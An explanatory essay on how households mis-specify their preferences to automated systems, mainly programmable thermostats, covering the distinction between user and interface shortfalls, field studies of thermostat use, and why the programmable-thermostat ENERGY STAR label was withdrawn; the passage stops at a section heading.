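# When End Users Mis-specify Their Own Preferences to Automated Systems

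## What it means to mis-specify a preference

A household wants the house to be warm when people come home. Its thermostat accepts only clock times and temperatures, so somebody has to turn the wish into a schedule, perhaps 70°F from six in the evening. If the family gets back at half past five, or if the furnace needs two hours to heat the rooms, they walk into a cold house even though the thermostat followed the schedule exactly.

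A specification is whatever a user gives a system to act on, such as a schedule, setting, rule or written request. Users mis-specify a preference when their specification makes the system serve them worse than another they could have given. People do this with privacy settings, autopilots, home-automation rules and requests to AI assistants. Researchers have measured it best in home heating, which is a good place to start because the preference is simple and a sensor can record the result.

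### How a thermostat takes instructions

*How people use thermostats in homes*, a 2011 research review by Peffer, Pritoni and colleagues, describes a basic thermostat as a temperature sensor, a switch that controls the heating or cooling equipment, and a loop that compares the measured temperature with a target, called the setpoint. In winter, the switch turns the furnace on when the room falls below the setpoint and off when the room has warmed up. A small band around the setpoint, typically one degree Fahrenheit either way, keeps the equipment from switching constantly.

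A programmable thermostat adds a clock and a memory, so the user can enter a schedule of setpoints for different times of day. A setback is a setpoint that the user lowers in winter or raises in summer to save energy while people sleep or are out. *Programmable Thermostats*, a page from the US efficiency label ENERGY STAR, lists the schedule that came with these devices, which later lost the label. For heating, the schedule is at most 70°F from 6 a.m., at least 8 degrees lower from 8 a.m., at most 70°F again from 6 p.m., and at least 8 degrees lower from 10 p.m. The US Department of Energy estimates that a setback of 7 to 10 degrees for eight hours a day can save as much as 10% a year on heating and cooling.

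Users can depart from their own schedule in two ways. An override changes the temperature temporarily, typically until the next scheduled change. A hold suspends the schedule and keeps one setpoint until the user cancels it, which in effect turns a programmable thermostat back into a manual one. Peffer and colleagues warn that manufacturers use the same words, including "hold" and "recovery", for functions that work very differently.

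Some thermostats start heating early so that the house reaches the setpoint at the scheduled time, while others only start at that time. In *PreHeat*, Scott, Brush and colleagues recorded average heating rates from 1.5 to 3°C an hour in a trial in five family homes in Seattle and in Cambridge, England. At those rates, a house that has cooled by the full 8°F (about 4.4°C) takes one and a half to three hours to warm up again. Depending on the thermostat, a family that enters "6 p.m., 70°F" can therefore come home at six to a warm house or to one that doesn't reach 70°F until as late as nine.

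### From the wish to the result

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman divided the use of a device into seven stages, which the teaching notes *the interaction* list. The user establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies actions, executes them, perceives the state of the system, interprets it, and evaluates it against the goal. A heating schedule runs unattended for months, so slightly different stages are more useful here. Someone forms a wish, puts it in the system's terms, and enters it. The system then executes the instruction, and someone notices the result and, with luck, revises the instruction. Things can go wrong at any of these stages.

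Users may not have formed a preference before a system asks for it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a study of how people describe the feed they would like to see, concludes that users often construct their preferences during the interaction rather than simply retrieving them from memory. A family that has never slept in a 62°F bedroom may have no settled view about it until they try it.

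Users have to translate a wish into the system's terms. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) treat every control as a language, in which setting a switch counts as an expression, and ask whether users can express what they want in that language and whether they can do so concisely. They use the term "gulf of execution" for the distance between a user's goals and the commands a system offers. A language of times and temperatures can easily express "70°F at six" but cannot express "half an hour before the first of us gets back".

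Entering a preference is more mechanical, but it can be laborious. Peffer and colleagues cite one thermostat that took 28 steps to enter heating times, even though the times were the same every day of the week.

After execution, the user faces what Hutchins and colleagues call the gulf of evaluation, the work of finding out whether the goal has been achieved. In their example, a person trying to control how fast a water tank fills has only a gauge of the current level, so they have to watch it and work out the rate. Heating is harder to evaluate because a house warms and cools slowly, and the effect of a change arrives long after the change. If a schedule heats an empty house all afternoon, the only sign is a bill some weeks later. Even a family that does notice may only press the override button, which corrects the heating for that evening but leaves the mistake in the schedule.

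### Two kinds of shortfall

Some of these errors are unavoidable for any user because the interface has no option for what they want. It helps to measure those errors separately.

Let u be the user's valuation, a number for how good an outcome is by the user's own lights, and let f(s) be what the system does with specification s. Then:

User's shortfall = max u(f(s′)) − u(f(s)), with the maximum over every specification s′ that the system accepts.

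Interface's shortfall = max u(x) − max u(f(s′)), with the first maximum over every outcome x that the equipment could produce.

Suppose a household gets home at half past five on some weekdays and at seven on others, unpredictably. Ideally, the furnace would start just early enough each time, an outcome the household values at 10. The best fixed schedule warms the rooms by half past five every weekday, which wastes some gas on the late days, and the household values it at 8. But the household has left the factory setting of six o'clock in place, so the house is cold when they get home on the early days, and it values that outcome at 5. The user's shortfall is 8 − 5 = 3, and the interface's shortfall is 10 − 8 = 2. A more careful user could recover at most 3, because recovering the other 2 requires a different interface, for instance one that uses a phone's location to detect when someone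 is heading home.

A user mis-specifies a preference exactly when their shortfall is above zero. A household that had entered the best fixed schedule would still lose 2, but it would not have mis-specified anything.

The outcome f(s) covers weeks of changing weather and of people coming and going, so the values are averages over many days, and one unusual day, such as when someone is ill, does not make a schedule a mistake. The alternatives s′ include only schedules, not fresh adjustments every day. If daily adjustments counted, a tireless user could get close to 10 with an ordinary thermostat, and nearly all of the interface's shortfall would be counted as the user's. The definition of u also leaves out the effort of finding and entering a better schedule. A household faced with 28 steps might sensibly settle for 5, so the term "user's shortfall" identifies where the loss occurs without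 assigning blame.

A more basic objection is that no single number can measure both comfort and gas use. Scott and colleagues raise it against an earlier system that converted discomfort into dollars, because the exchange rate is nonlinear, differs between people and changes over time. The definitions still hold, since they only require the user to have some way of trading comfort against gas. But Scott and colleagues are right about the practical difficulty, and anyone who wants to put figures on the shortfalls has to deal with it.

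*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) formalises the same structure for robot learning. A designer has a true reward function in mind, which scores how well things are going, but must pick a proxy from an available set. The robot acts on the proxy, and the true reward function scores the resulting behaviour. The true reward function corresponds to u, the proxy to s, and the robot's behaviour under the proxy to f(s).

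The *PreHeat* trial comes close to measuring the interface's shortfall in real houses. Over an average of 61 days per home, Scott and colleagues alternated daily between the household's own schedule and an algorithm that predicted from past days when people would be in. Both used the same furnace and setpoints and differed only in which setpoint they chose at a given moment. The researchers measured how long each home was occupied but more than 1°C below its setpoint for occupied hours. In the three American homes, the algorithm cut this cold time by 84% to 92%, while gas use ranged from 2% less to 5% more. In the two English homes, where the researchers controlled each room separately, cold time fell by 38% and 60%, and gas use fell by 18% and 8%.

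Strictly, a gap like that contains both shortfalls, because nobody knows whether the households had entered the best schedules available to them. But there is reason to attribute most of it to the interface. The homes belonged to the researchers or their colleagues, who had updated their schedules before the comparison and asked for no changes afterwards. Even so, the schedules predicted who would be home less accurately than the algorithm did, by a median of 10 percentage points. Weekends were hard to predict, and two of the households had given up trying and heated all day. Five homes of this sort cannot show how large the interface's shortfall is for most people, and the user's shortfall is probably larger elsewhere than among engineers who were paying attention.

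### How to tell that an instruction failed

Researchers cannot measure u directly, so they have to infer it, using four main tests. Each test can go wrong in a different way.

In principle, the cleanest way to identify a mis-specified preference is to ask people what they want before they use the device, then compare their answers with the settings they choose. But intentions can change. In the user study of *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), people expressed their preferences about a robot's traffic rules by choosing between possible paths, and almost half of them wanted to change their specification along the way. If someone's final setting differs from their first statement, the setting may be the better guide to what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* found that people also answer questions they have no strong feelings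 about, so a mismatch may concern something the user hardly values.

Counting overrides can easily mislead as a way to measure mis-specified preferences. An override is a revealed preference (what a person's choices suggest they want), and it can conflict with the stated preference in a schedule even when the schedule matches what the person usually wants. In the *PreHeat* homes, people overrode the system 23 times to get heat when it was not heating, and 21 of those overrides came on days when the fixed schedule was in use. They happened when people were ill, on holiday at home, or in the house for some other reason when they were scheduled to be out. The family's usual preference had not changed, and its schedule may well have been the best one for an ordinary week.

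The opposite mistake is to assume that people who leave a setting alone are satisfied with it. *Thermostat wars?* (Sintov, White and Walpole, 2019) uses two weeks of daily diaries from people in 112 households in Columbus, Ohio. On days when a disagreement about the temperature went unresolved, participants were less likely to report that anyone had adjusted the thermostat. The diaries contain only 31 such disagreements and give one person's account of each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, a person can be cold and leave the thermostat alone to avoid an argument.

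One could instead show users the result and ask whether it is what they wanted. This seems the most direct of the four, because it asks about the outcome itself, which is what u is supposed to value. It depends on the user being a good judge at that moment. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on AI assistants, describes two ways this can fail. In false satisfaction, an exchange feels successful at the time but works against the user's longer-term goals. In anchoring, the first result becomes the reference point, and the user stops looking for better ones. A simpler problem is that people can judge only the part they see. A family asked in a warm kitchen at seven in the evening will approve of a schedule that has also been heating the empty house since noon. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) makes a related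 distinction between checking that an AI system's output meets the user's intent and understanding that output.

That leaves measured outcomes, above all energy use. Energy savings are hard to attribute to a thermostat. Peffer and colleagues point out that researchers cannot observe a saving directly; they have to compare two periods or two sets of homes, and the weather, the other appliances and the occupants all differ between them. Even a perfect figure for energy saved would not show whether the thermostat did what its user wanted. A family with a newborn that wants 70°F day and night, enters it, and gets it has no shortfall, despite a large gas bill. If another family misjudges its schedule and sits in coats until eight, its low energy use would still count as a success. Much of the thermostat literature was designed to measure energy savings, not whether users got what they wanted.

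Measuring the temperature comes closer to capturing what people care about, but still misses some of it. *Longitudinal monitoring of twenty homes reveals spatiotemporal dynamics* (Kang, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard engineering model of comfort with answers to short comfort surveys sent to residents' phones in Massachusetts and Colorado. Of 192 answers expressing dissatisfaction, 151 came in conditions that the model rates as acceptable to at least 80% of people.

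### Cold houses with other causes

A household can be uncomfortable without having mis-specified anything. The equipment may fail to carry out its instructions. In one *PreHeat* home, a radio module hung and somebody had to restart it by hand, so what the house did that day was not f(s). This kind of failure is easy to confuse with a thermostat that works properly but is in the wrong place. Kang and colleagues found that the largest difference between the thermostat's reading and the temperature of an occupied room averaged 4.0°F. A thermostat in the hall that keeps the hall at 70°F is working properly. If the family is in a colder bedroom, and the system accepts no instructions about bedrooms, most of the resulting loss is part of the interface's shortfall.

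Occupants may also want different things, in which case there is no single u. In the Columbus study, women preferred warmer rooms than men did and reported their own discomfort on an average of 0.77 days over the two weeks, against 0.21 for men. A schedule worth 8 to one person may be worth 4 to another, who may see the first person's considered choice as a mistake. How often this happens is less clear. In the six homes where Kang and colleagues had enough answers from two people, their average comfortable temperatures differed by only 0.65°F.

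Finally, the setpoint may serve someone else's goal. In demand-response programmes, an electricity company raises its customers' setpoints on hot afternoons to relieve the grid. Customers can nearly always override the change, sometimes by giving up their payment for taking part, and Kang and colleagues cite a programme in which up to 30% did. The living room is warm because of the company's specification, and the household's own may have been faultless. The factory schedule is a mixed case. Its setbacks are meant to save energy and aren't based on when a particular family comes home, but if a household could change them and leaves them in place, they become its own specification for the purpose of counting shortfalls.

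## Why programmable thermostats lost their ENERGY STAR label

The US government promoted programmable thermostats for nearly fifteen years through the ENERGY STAR label, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy ran together. EPA withdrew the label from these thermostats at the end of 2009 because it could not establish that they saved energy, and it attributed the lack of proven savings to how people used them. The studies behind the decision support a narrower conclusion than that people cannot program a thermostat, because the energy a thermostat saves depends on what its owners did before they had it as well as on what they enter afterwards.

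### The label and its withdrawal

ENERGY STAR began labelling programmable thermostats in 1995, awarding the label based on a model's features. According to an ENERGY STAR sales sheet for contractors, qualifying thermostats came with the default schedule and could keep separate weekday and weekend programs, each with four or more settings. *Destined to Disappoint* (Malinick, Wilairat and colleagues, 2012) quotes an EPA figure of 10% to 30% savings on a household's heating and cooling bills. In *Programmable Thermostat At A Glance*, ENERGY STAR promised savings of about $180 a year "with proper use".

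Estimates like these come from engineering calculations. Simulations from 1978, which Malinick and colleagues cite, showed that a household uses roughly 1% less gas for each degree Fahrenheit it lowers the temperature over an eight-hour night. The physics is sound, but the calculations assume that people will use the setback and that they weren't already lowering the temperature.

EPA started working on new criteria with manufacturers in 2002 and circulated a draft in October 2003, but the draft never took effect. In January 2006, EPA (2006) told manufacturers that it had seen no conclusive evidence that labelled thermostats saved energy or money. It had shown them five field studies in which homes with programmable thermostats achieved no significant savings over homes with ordinary ones. It proposed to replace the product standard with an education campaign, aimed mainly at the roughly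 50% of households that did not lower the temperature at night. Malinick and colleagues quote EPA's slogan from the same month, "only the behavior saves, not the box." Since the studies suggested that the savings came from behaviour, manufacturers could print the campaign's graphic on any thermostat, programmable or not.

Besides savings, EPA was concerned with whether the label helped buyers tell better products from worse ones, as an ENERGY STAR label is supposed to. The trade paper ACHR News reported in September 2008 that EPA had found little difference between labelled and unlabelled programmable thermostats. The label could therefore fail to guide buyers even if every programmable thermostat on the market saved energy.

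At a meeting in February 2007, some manufacturers argued that removing the label would confuse customers, and that adding educational material to the existing standard would achieve more than abandoning it. A product specialist at Lennox, which makes heating equipment, told ACHR News that consumers might conclude that programmable thermostats no longer saved energy. EPA dropped the idea of a separate educational mark and in February 2008 finalised a light revision of the standard, which required that customers be able to change the settings "with little difficulty". EPA also set the label to lapse at the end of 2009 if there were no new criteria by March of that year. The next draft came out on 29 October 2009, seven months late, and EPA suspended the label on 31 December. ENERGY STAR's *Programmable Thermostats Specification* still attributes the suspension to continuing "questions concerning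 the net energy savings", though it grants that the devices could save significant amounts of energy.

### The studies with no significant savings

EPA did not name the five studies in its letter. ACHR News dates the research behind the review to between 1996 and 2004, and Malinick and colleagues cite three studies from those years with disappointing results, which are probably among the five. Cross and Judd (1997) found that savings fell short of the estimates because some homeowners stopped using their programmable thermostats and many had already been lowering the temperature by hand. Haiad and colleagues (2004) predicted savings by feeding occupants' behaviour into a simulation, so their study is less of a field measurement than EPA's description suggests. *Programmable Thermostats that Go Berserk?* (Nevius and Pigg, 2000) reports a survey of Wisconsin homes and is the most informative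 of the three because it recorded both how people used their thermostats and how much gas they burned.

Nevius and Pigg studied 299 owner-occupied houses that the Energy Center of Wisconsin had chosen at random. Auditors measured each house's insulation and air leakage and noted the type of thermostat. The residents filled in a questionnaire about the temperatures they kept, and the researchers collected the utility bills. A third of the households had a programmable thermostat, and 83% of those said they used its automatic features. That share may be a little high, since a larger telephone survey in the same state found 72%.

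Households with programmable thermostats did lower the temperature more. Only 17% of them kept it unchanged at night, against 50% of households with manual thermostats. But they also kept their homes warmer when they were up:

| Average reported winter temperature | Manual | Programmable |
|---|---|---|
| While people slept | 66.9°F | 65.7°F |
| While someone was home and awake | 68.7°F | 69.4°F |
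| While nobody was home during the day | 66.4°F | 65.8°F |
| Overall, weighted by weekday hours at home | 67.8°F | 67.7°F |

The deeper setbacks and the warmer waking hours almost cancelled out. Nevius and Pigg estimated that lowering the average setpoint by one degree cuts a heating bill by a little over 3%, so a difference of a tenth of a degree would change the bill by about 0.3%.

They then checked this against real gas use in the 147 gas-heated homes where they could separate heating from other uses. Their regression compared weather-adjusted heating energy per square foot, controlling for insulation and air leakage. Homes with programmable thermostats used about 2.5% less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 90% confidence interval ran from 10% less to 5% more.

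An interval that wide is poor evidence that the thermostats save nothing. It rules out the 15% or more that some advocates were promising, but it still includes 10%, the bottom of EPA's range. The study also compared different households, and those with programmable thermostats scored slightly higher on a measure of interest in saving energy. It does show that households with programmable thermostats did not, on average, have noticeably lower setpoints than those without.

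### Evidence of savings and the manufacturers' case

Research commissioned by GasNetworks, which ran a rebate scheme for labelled thermostats in the north-eastern United States, did find definite gas savings among customers with programmable thermostats, according to ACHR News. The research ended in March 2006, two months after EPA's letter. EPA judged the study too limited and too tied to New England, and added that it "does not prove that the [EnergyStar] label made a difference". The regional objection is reasonable for a national label. The remark about the label concerns whether labelled models were better than other programmable thermostats, and programmable thermostats could save much more gas than manual ones even if they were not.

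A 2007 billing analysis of the same scheme, apparently part of the same research, also complicates the explanation that people had already been saving energy by hand. Malinick and colleagues report that, among households without the new thermostats, those who said they adjusted their manual thermostats used 2,500 cubic feet more gas than the rest. Perhaps their houses were larger or draughtier. They may also have forgotten to turn the heating down more often than they remembered to, in which case automation could have helped them more than they thought.

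The thermostat makers did not really dispute the Wisconsin findings. In March 2001, Honeywell's thermostat business leader, Don Miller, told ACHR News that he agreed with most of the study, and that someone who already lowered the temperature by hand would see no difference in the monthly bill. He proposed education and thermostats that were easier to use. John Sartain of White-Rodgers, another manufacturer, said that a user could save as much as 33% with two setbacks of 10°F a day, depending on where they lived. That may well be true of a well-chosen schedule in a house that had none, but Nevius and Pigg had measured what owners actually did. ACHR News added that the house would be warm when people got out of bed, a benefit that neither the label nor the studies counted.

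Honeywell's research lent some support to the view that programmable thermostats were too hard to use. ACHR News reported in 2008 that the company had found that 70% of homeowners considered them too difficult to operate. If that difficulty were the main reason for the missing savings, a simpler thermostat or a helpful installer should have recovered most of those savings.

### What people did with the old thermostat

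Malinick and colleagues evaluated a scheme that came close to testing this. In 2010, a utility sent installers door to door to replace small businesses' manual thermostats for free. The installers also programmed the new thermostats to each customer's preferences, so hardly any customers had to work out how to do it themselves. In spring 2011, the evaluators telephoned 194 customers and got usable answers from 180.

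The scheme's predicted savings depended on two assumptions: that customers had kept their old thermostats at a constant temperature, and that they would run their new ones with setbacks. Malinick and colleagues set out the four combinations of old and new behavior in a two-by-two table, reproduced here with the share of customers in each cell. The shares total slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

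| | New thermostat kept constant | New thermostat set back |
|---|---|---|
| **Old thermostat kept constant** | No savings (9%) | Savings (27%) |
| **Old thermostat set back by hand** | Higher energy use (1%) | Savings, no change or higher use (64%) |

Only a change from a constant temperature to a programmed setback is sure to save energy, though the amount depends on the settings. Just 27% of the customers had made that change. Nearly all of the others had already been turning the temperature down outside working hours and continued to do so, mostly by program but sometimes by hand. Only 10% of the customers used no setback with the new thermostat, so difficulty with programming can explain very little of the scheme's disappointing results.

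Malinick and colleagues estimated the missing savings using degree-hours, the size of a setback in degrees multiplied by its length in hours. They compared the increase in degree-hours that the scheme had assumed with the increase implied by customers' answers. Customers achieved 37.4% of the expected increase for gas heating and 26.6% for electric cooling. They treated these percentages as the share of expected energy savings that customers achieved, but the percentages refer to degree-hours, and nobody metered the energy.

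The figures also rely on customers' memory of how they used their old thermostats, which installers had removed. The evaluators visited a few businesses and found that the new settings matched what customers had told them by phone, but nobody could check the old settings. The calculation assumes that customers who reported lowering the temperature each night never forgot to do so. If many forgot, the new thermostats saved more than 37.4% of what the scheme expected.

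Some evidence suggests the habit was common in homes too. Malinick and colleagues cite a Seattle survey in which 60% of residential customers with manual thermostats lowered them at night. They also quote 67% for Wisconsin, but Nevius and Pigg's own table implies about 44%. Even at 44%, a scheme will badly overestimate its savings if it assumes that nobody lowers a manual thermostat at night.

### A warmer morning for a little more gas

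After customers who already used setbacks got the new thermostats, the size of their setbacks did not change significantly, but the setbacks became shorter, by an average of 1.49 hours a week for heating and 3.85 for cooling. Malinick and colleagues call the reason unclear, but suggest that staff had previously turned the heating up when they arrived and down when they left, and now had a program that started a little before they arrived and stopped a little after they left. If they are right, these customers were using slightly more energy than before.

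The same thing can happen in a house. Suppose a household keeps its rooms at 68°F during the day, turns the thermostat down to 64°F at ten in the evening, and turns it up again on getting up at nine. The setback is 4°F for 11 hours:

4 × 11 = 44 degree-hours a night.

The household then buys a programmable thermostat and sets it to start warming the house at seven, so that the rooms are comfortable by nine. The setback now lasts 9 hours:

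4 × 9 = 36 degree-hours a night.

The household has lost 8 degree-hours of setback, which raises its gas use by about 1% under the rule of thumb from the 1978 simulations. An efficiency scheme that assumed the household previously kept a constant 68°F would still credit the new thermostat with 36 degree-hours of setback, a saving of about 4.5% by the same rule.

Neither percentage shows whether the household's members are better off. They are if they would gladly pay 1% more for a warm kitchen at breakfast. With the manual thermostat, they couldn't heat the house before somebody got up unless they left the heat on all night, so part of their gain came from reducing the interface's shortfall. The gas bill went up, but the schedule they chose did what they intended.

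Now suppose that their neighbours, who had the same habits and like to sleep in a cold bedroom, enter seven o'clock when they meant nine. Their setback also falls from 44 to 36 degree-hours, and their gas use rises by about 1%. They are paying for two extra hours of heating that they find a nuisance, and the same thermostat could have run the schedule they wanted. They have clearly mis-specified their preference, but the two houses would look the same in an energy study.

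### The label for connected thermostats

After the suspension, EPA at first intended to address ease of use directly. In February 2010, it announced a new standard for "climate controls" that would include a measure of usability, to be developed with the Department of Energy, and planned to finish by October (EPA, 2010). Such a measure was feasible, as Berkeley Lab's *Measuring the Usability of Programmable Thermostats* describes tests in which researchers ranked five models by how quickly people completed the same tasks on them.

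It is less certain that a more usable thermostat saves more energy. *Field Evaluation of Programmable Thermostats* describes a trial in which researchers at Fraunhofer CSE in Massachusetts randomly assigned a highly usable model or a basic one to the 77 apartments of an affordable-housing complex, then recorded room temperatures and furnace activity over a heating season. They expected residents with the more usable model to save more energy, mainly by lowering the temperature at night, but found that usability had no influence on energy-saving behaviour. Those residents may still have found it easier to get the temperatures they liked, but the researchers were looking for lower temperature settings.

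EPA finalised a new standard on 23 December 2016, more than six years after its 2010 deadline, and announced it the following March. In June 2014, the agency had dropped its minimum criteria for ease of use and decided to judge thermostats by the savings they achieved in people's homes, according to ENERGY STAR's *Connected Thermostats Specification Version 1*. Internet-connected thermostats made this possible because they could transmit data on their operation. In *ENERGY STAR Ends the Thermostat Wars by Introducing First-Ever Smart Thermostat Specification* (2017), EPA promised the average user savings of more than 8% on heating and cooling, or about $50 a year. That was far less than the $180 promised for the old programmable models, and a later randomised trial by Clapp, List and colleagues (2022) found little evidence of any significant effect on energy use.

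According to a Department of Energy presentation (2023), a manufacturer seeking certification collects a year of hourly data from hundreds of thermostats in use, including indoor and outdoor temperatures, settings, and heating and cooling run times. EPA's software then estimates how much less the equipment ran than it would have at a constant temperature. This is much better than labelling a thermostat for its features, because a model whose owners never use a setback will score badly.

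But the comparison with a constant temperature repeats one of the assumptions that made the earlier estimates wrong. The household that used to turn its heating down by hand for 11 hours a night used more gas with its new thermostat, yet the thermostat would score well. The measure is suited to comparing thermostats with one another, but it correctly estimates savings only for buyers who previously kept the temperature constant.

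A thermostat's savings score can also fail to reflect wasted energy. Many heat pumps have a backup electric heater that uses much more power, and a deep setback can trigger it when the house warms up again. In a draft revision, EPA (2022) proposed a minimum standard for backup heat use so that a thermostat could no longer score well on savings while wasting energy in the mornings. EPA also said it lacked the funds to pursue several other changes that manufacturers and utilities had suggested.

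That revision remains unfinished. The latest draft listed in ENERGY STAR's *Smart Thermostats Specification Version 2* dates from November 2024. Manufacturers still certify their products under the original version, which ENERGY STAR's *Connected Thermostats for Partners* lists as the current standard, with field data due in February 2026. The Department of Energy became the programme's lead agency on 3 March 2026 under EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). The two agencies released a transition plan on 28 August, and the transfer will be complete by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* cites the plan's acknowledgement that EPA has not been updating specifications, so a new thermostat standard is unlikely before the transfer is complete.

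### Different households behind the same energy figures

EPA read the energy evidence fairly when it withdrew the original label. Installing a programmable thermostat in an ordinary home did not reliably reduce the home's energy use, and the large savings EPA had advertised did not appear. The agency's explanation, "user behavior", is much less precise, because it covers both people who could not get the thermostat to do what they wanted and people who got what they wanted but did not save energy.

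Nevius and Pigg interviewed a tenth of their Wisconsin households in person. Fourteen of these had a manual thermostat and did not want to replace it. Seven kept the temperature constant, and six of the seven said they would still do so with a programmable model. Some people did not want one because somebody was almost always home during the day, or because they had no interest in a cooler house at night. A programmable thermostat would save nothing in such a home, and a constant temperature might be the best specification its owners could give. The other seven households turned the heating down by hand, and six of them saw no point in a device that would do it for them.

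A few people expected to have trouble. Some called themselves "technologically impaired", and some kept such irregular hours that they thought they would give up on programming, leave the temperature constant, and pay more than before. The paper's title comes from one person who had heard of a thermostat that "went berserk" and overheated a house.

Five of the households interviewed already had programmable thermostats. Three were happy with them and believed they saved money. Two had stopped using the programs. One had lost the instructions, could not reset the thermostat after a power cut, and was left with a constant temperature. The other disliked the factory settings, could not work out how to change them even with the instructions, and pressed the override whenever it wanted a different temperature. Assuming that both thermostats could have held a schedule their owners preferred, these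 are real mis-specifications. Two households are far too few to show how common this is, and neither case could have been detected from gas bills, since a constant temperature, for example, costs the same whether or not the household chose it.

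## What households actually enter into their thermostats

Gas bills don't show whether a thermostat is following a schedule, so researchers have had to check the thermostats themselves. In the largest check, in summer 2003, the manufacturer Carrier remotely read the operating mode of 35,471 programmable thermostats in the areas of four electricity companies in New York and southern California. It found 47% following a program and 53% in hold. The share following a program was 65% in the two Californian areas, so it must have been below 47% in New York. Peffer and colleagues, who report the figures in their 2011 review, could not explain the difference.

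Carrier's count does not rely on anyone's memory, and with so many thermostats the sampling error is negligible. But it covers one summer in two states, in homes with a connected thermostat of a kind that few people owned in 2003, and researchers know of it only through private correspondence. The 53% is not a failure rate, because the operating mode doesn't show who entered a program or why somebody pressed hold. A household in hold may have forgotten to cancel it, or may want 74°F day and night. A household in program mode may be following times that the factory chose.

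### Photographs and answers

In late winter 2010, a weatherization organisation surveyed 20 low-income families in Wisconsin and photographed their thermostats. *How People Actually Use Thermostats* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues) compares the photographs with the families' answers. Seventeen of the 20 families (85%) said they used the programming features to raise or lower the temperature automatically. In the photographs, only six thermostats (30%) were running a program. Nine were set to hold, two were manual models, one was off, and two were unreadable. Even if both unreadable thermostats were running programs, at least nine of the 17 families gave an answer that didn't match their photograph.

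A few of those nine may have accurately described what they usually do. A photograph captures one moment, and a family that usually follows its program might have pressed hold that morning because someone was ill. This is unlikely to explain most of them.

In *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats*, Pritoni, Meier and colleagues (2015) made the same comparison with people from across the United States. In September 2010 they posted a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They offered 40 cents for the answers and another $2 for a readable photograph of the thermostat. They included nonsense questions, such as whether the thermostat was on the ceiling, to catch careless respondents. They ended up with 192 people in 38 states, and 30 photographs.

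About 80 of the 192 respondents said they had a programmable thermostat, and 39% of these owners did not use the programming. A third of the 30 photographed thermostats were in hold, and about half of the people who sent in photographs of these had said they used programs. The paper gives margins of error of 7 percentage points for the 39% and 18 points for the half, but these seem to be based on all 192 respondents and all 30 photographs. The margin is nearer 11 points for the 80 or so owners and about 30 points for the ten or so thermostats in hold.

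The respondents were also unrepresentative. Mechanical Turk has too few older, poorer and less educated workers, and Pritoni and colleagues collected no demographic data that would let them correct for this. The 30 who sent photographs had to be willing and able to take a clear picture of a small screen, which may have left out the people who had the most trouble with their thermostats.

In about half of the homes, the setting in a photograph of the thermostat matched the temperature the respondent had reported. In about a quarter it did not, and most of the other photographs were too blurry to tell. Some respondents misreported their settings because they didn't know what kind of thermostat they had. One thermostat reported as programmable was a manual model with a digital display, and one reported as manual was an old clock-driven model that could run a setback. Pritoni and colleagues suggest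 that people may also forget settings they rarely change, have trouble calling up the program to check it, or, to please the researcher, report lower temperatures than they keep.

### The federal surveys

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) runs a much larger household survey every few years, which relies entirely on what people report. The 2024 round collected responses from nearly 17,000 households, according to EIA's *Residential Energy Consumption Survey (RECS)* (2026), but EIA's *2024 RECS Survey Data* (2026) schedules the heating and air-conditioning results for spring 2027. The newest figures on thermostat use are therefore from the 2020 round, in which EIA collected web and mail questionnaires from 18,496 households in late 2020 and early 2021. The *RECS derived variable codebook*, a guide to the data, lists how these households said they controlled the indoor temperature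 in winter:

| Method | Households | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Set one temperature and leave it | 7,806 | 42.2% |
| Adjust by hand at night or when nobody is home | 4,654 | 25.2% |
| Let a programmable or smart thermostat adjust it | 3,310 | 17.9% |
| Turn the equipment on or off as needed | 1,491 | 8.1% |
| Have no control over it | 438 | 2.4% |

These are shares of the people who responded, not weighted to represent the country. The pandemic also kept many people at home that winter, so a daytime setback would have been of little use to them.

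The 18% is a share of all households, many of which have no programmable thermostat. EIA's *One in eight U.S. homes uses a programmed thermostat* (2017) reports that in the 2015 round, more than two-thirds of households with both central air conditioning and a programmable thermostat controlled the temperature without programming the thermostat. Ten years earlier, according to Peffer and colleagues, 55% of owners said in the same survey that they used the thermostat to raise the temperature at night in summer.

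Owners may have given up on programming in those ten years, but part of the drop could come from the questions. In 2015, respondents had to pick one description of how they set the temperature, so someone who had a program but often adjusted it by hand might have chosen a different answer. Wording has had effects this large before. Peffer and colleagues report that after EIA added a clarifying phrase to its question about thermostat types, the number of households reporting a programmable model fell from 44.9 million in 1997 to 25.1 million in 2001. Households are unlikely to have removed nearly 20 million programmable thermostats in that time.

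### Tests with an assigned goal

None of these counts shows what the household wanted. A usability test assigns the goal, so any gap between that goal and the final setting is an error. Meier and colleagues ran one with six people in the participants' homes. They placed two thermostats next to the existing one and asked each person to set the date and time, enter a weekday schedule that suited them, raise the temperature by two degrees, and lower it for a two-week holiday. On one model, the programming buttons were under a cover that four of the six people could not open without help.

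Berkeley Lab's ranking of five models comes from a larger test, held in a laboratory in Berkeley. Perry, Aragon and colleagues (2011), in *Making Energy Savings Easier*, recruited 31 people aged 18 to 65, mostly through online classified advertisements. Each person tried two of the five models, so 12 or 13 people used each one. Twenty-two of the 31 said they had little or no experience with programmable thermostats.

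The easiest task was to switch the thermostat from "off" to "heat". *Measuring the Usability of Appliance Controls* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues, 2011) reports that about 26% of attempts failed and that over 30% of the participants needed between 31 seconds and two minutes. Success depended heavily on the design. *Facilitating energy savings with programmable thermostats* (Peffer, Perry and colleagues, 2012) found that everyone managed it within 30 seconds on a thermostat with a web page, while only 46% succeeded on a model with its switch behind a small cover that had nothing on it to show that it opened.

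The laboratory participants had never used the device, had no training and could move on to the next task, whereas people in a cold house keep trying, look for the manual or ask someone. The participants' failures therefore don't show that a quarter of households cannot turn their heating on. Laboratory failure rates are a better guide to functions that people use only once or twice a year, because an owner who has to find such a function again is almost like a first-time user.

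The laboratory test also provides little evidence of how many people could enter a schedule if they wanted one. Meier and colleagues list programming a Monday-to-Friday schedule as the last of six tasks, but they report results for only three simpler ones.

### When no schedule is a good choice

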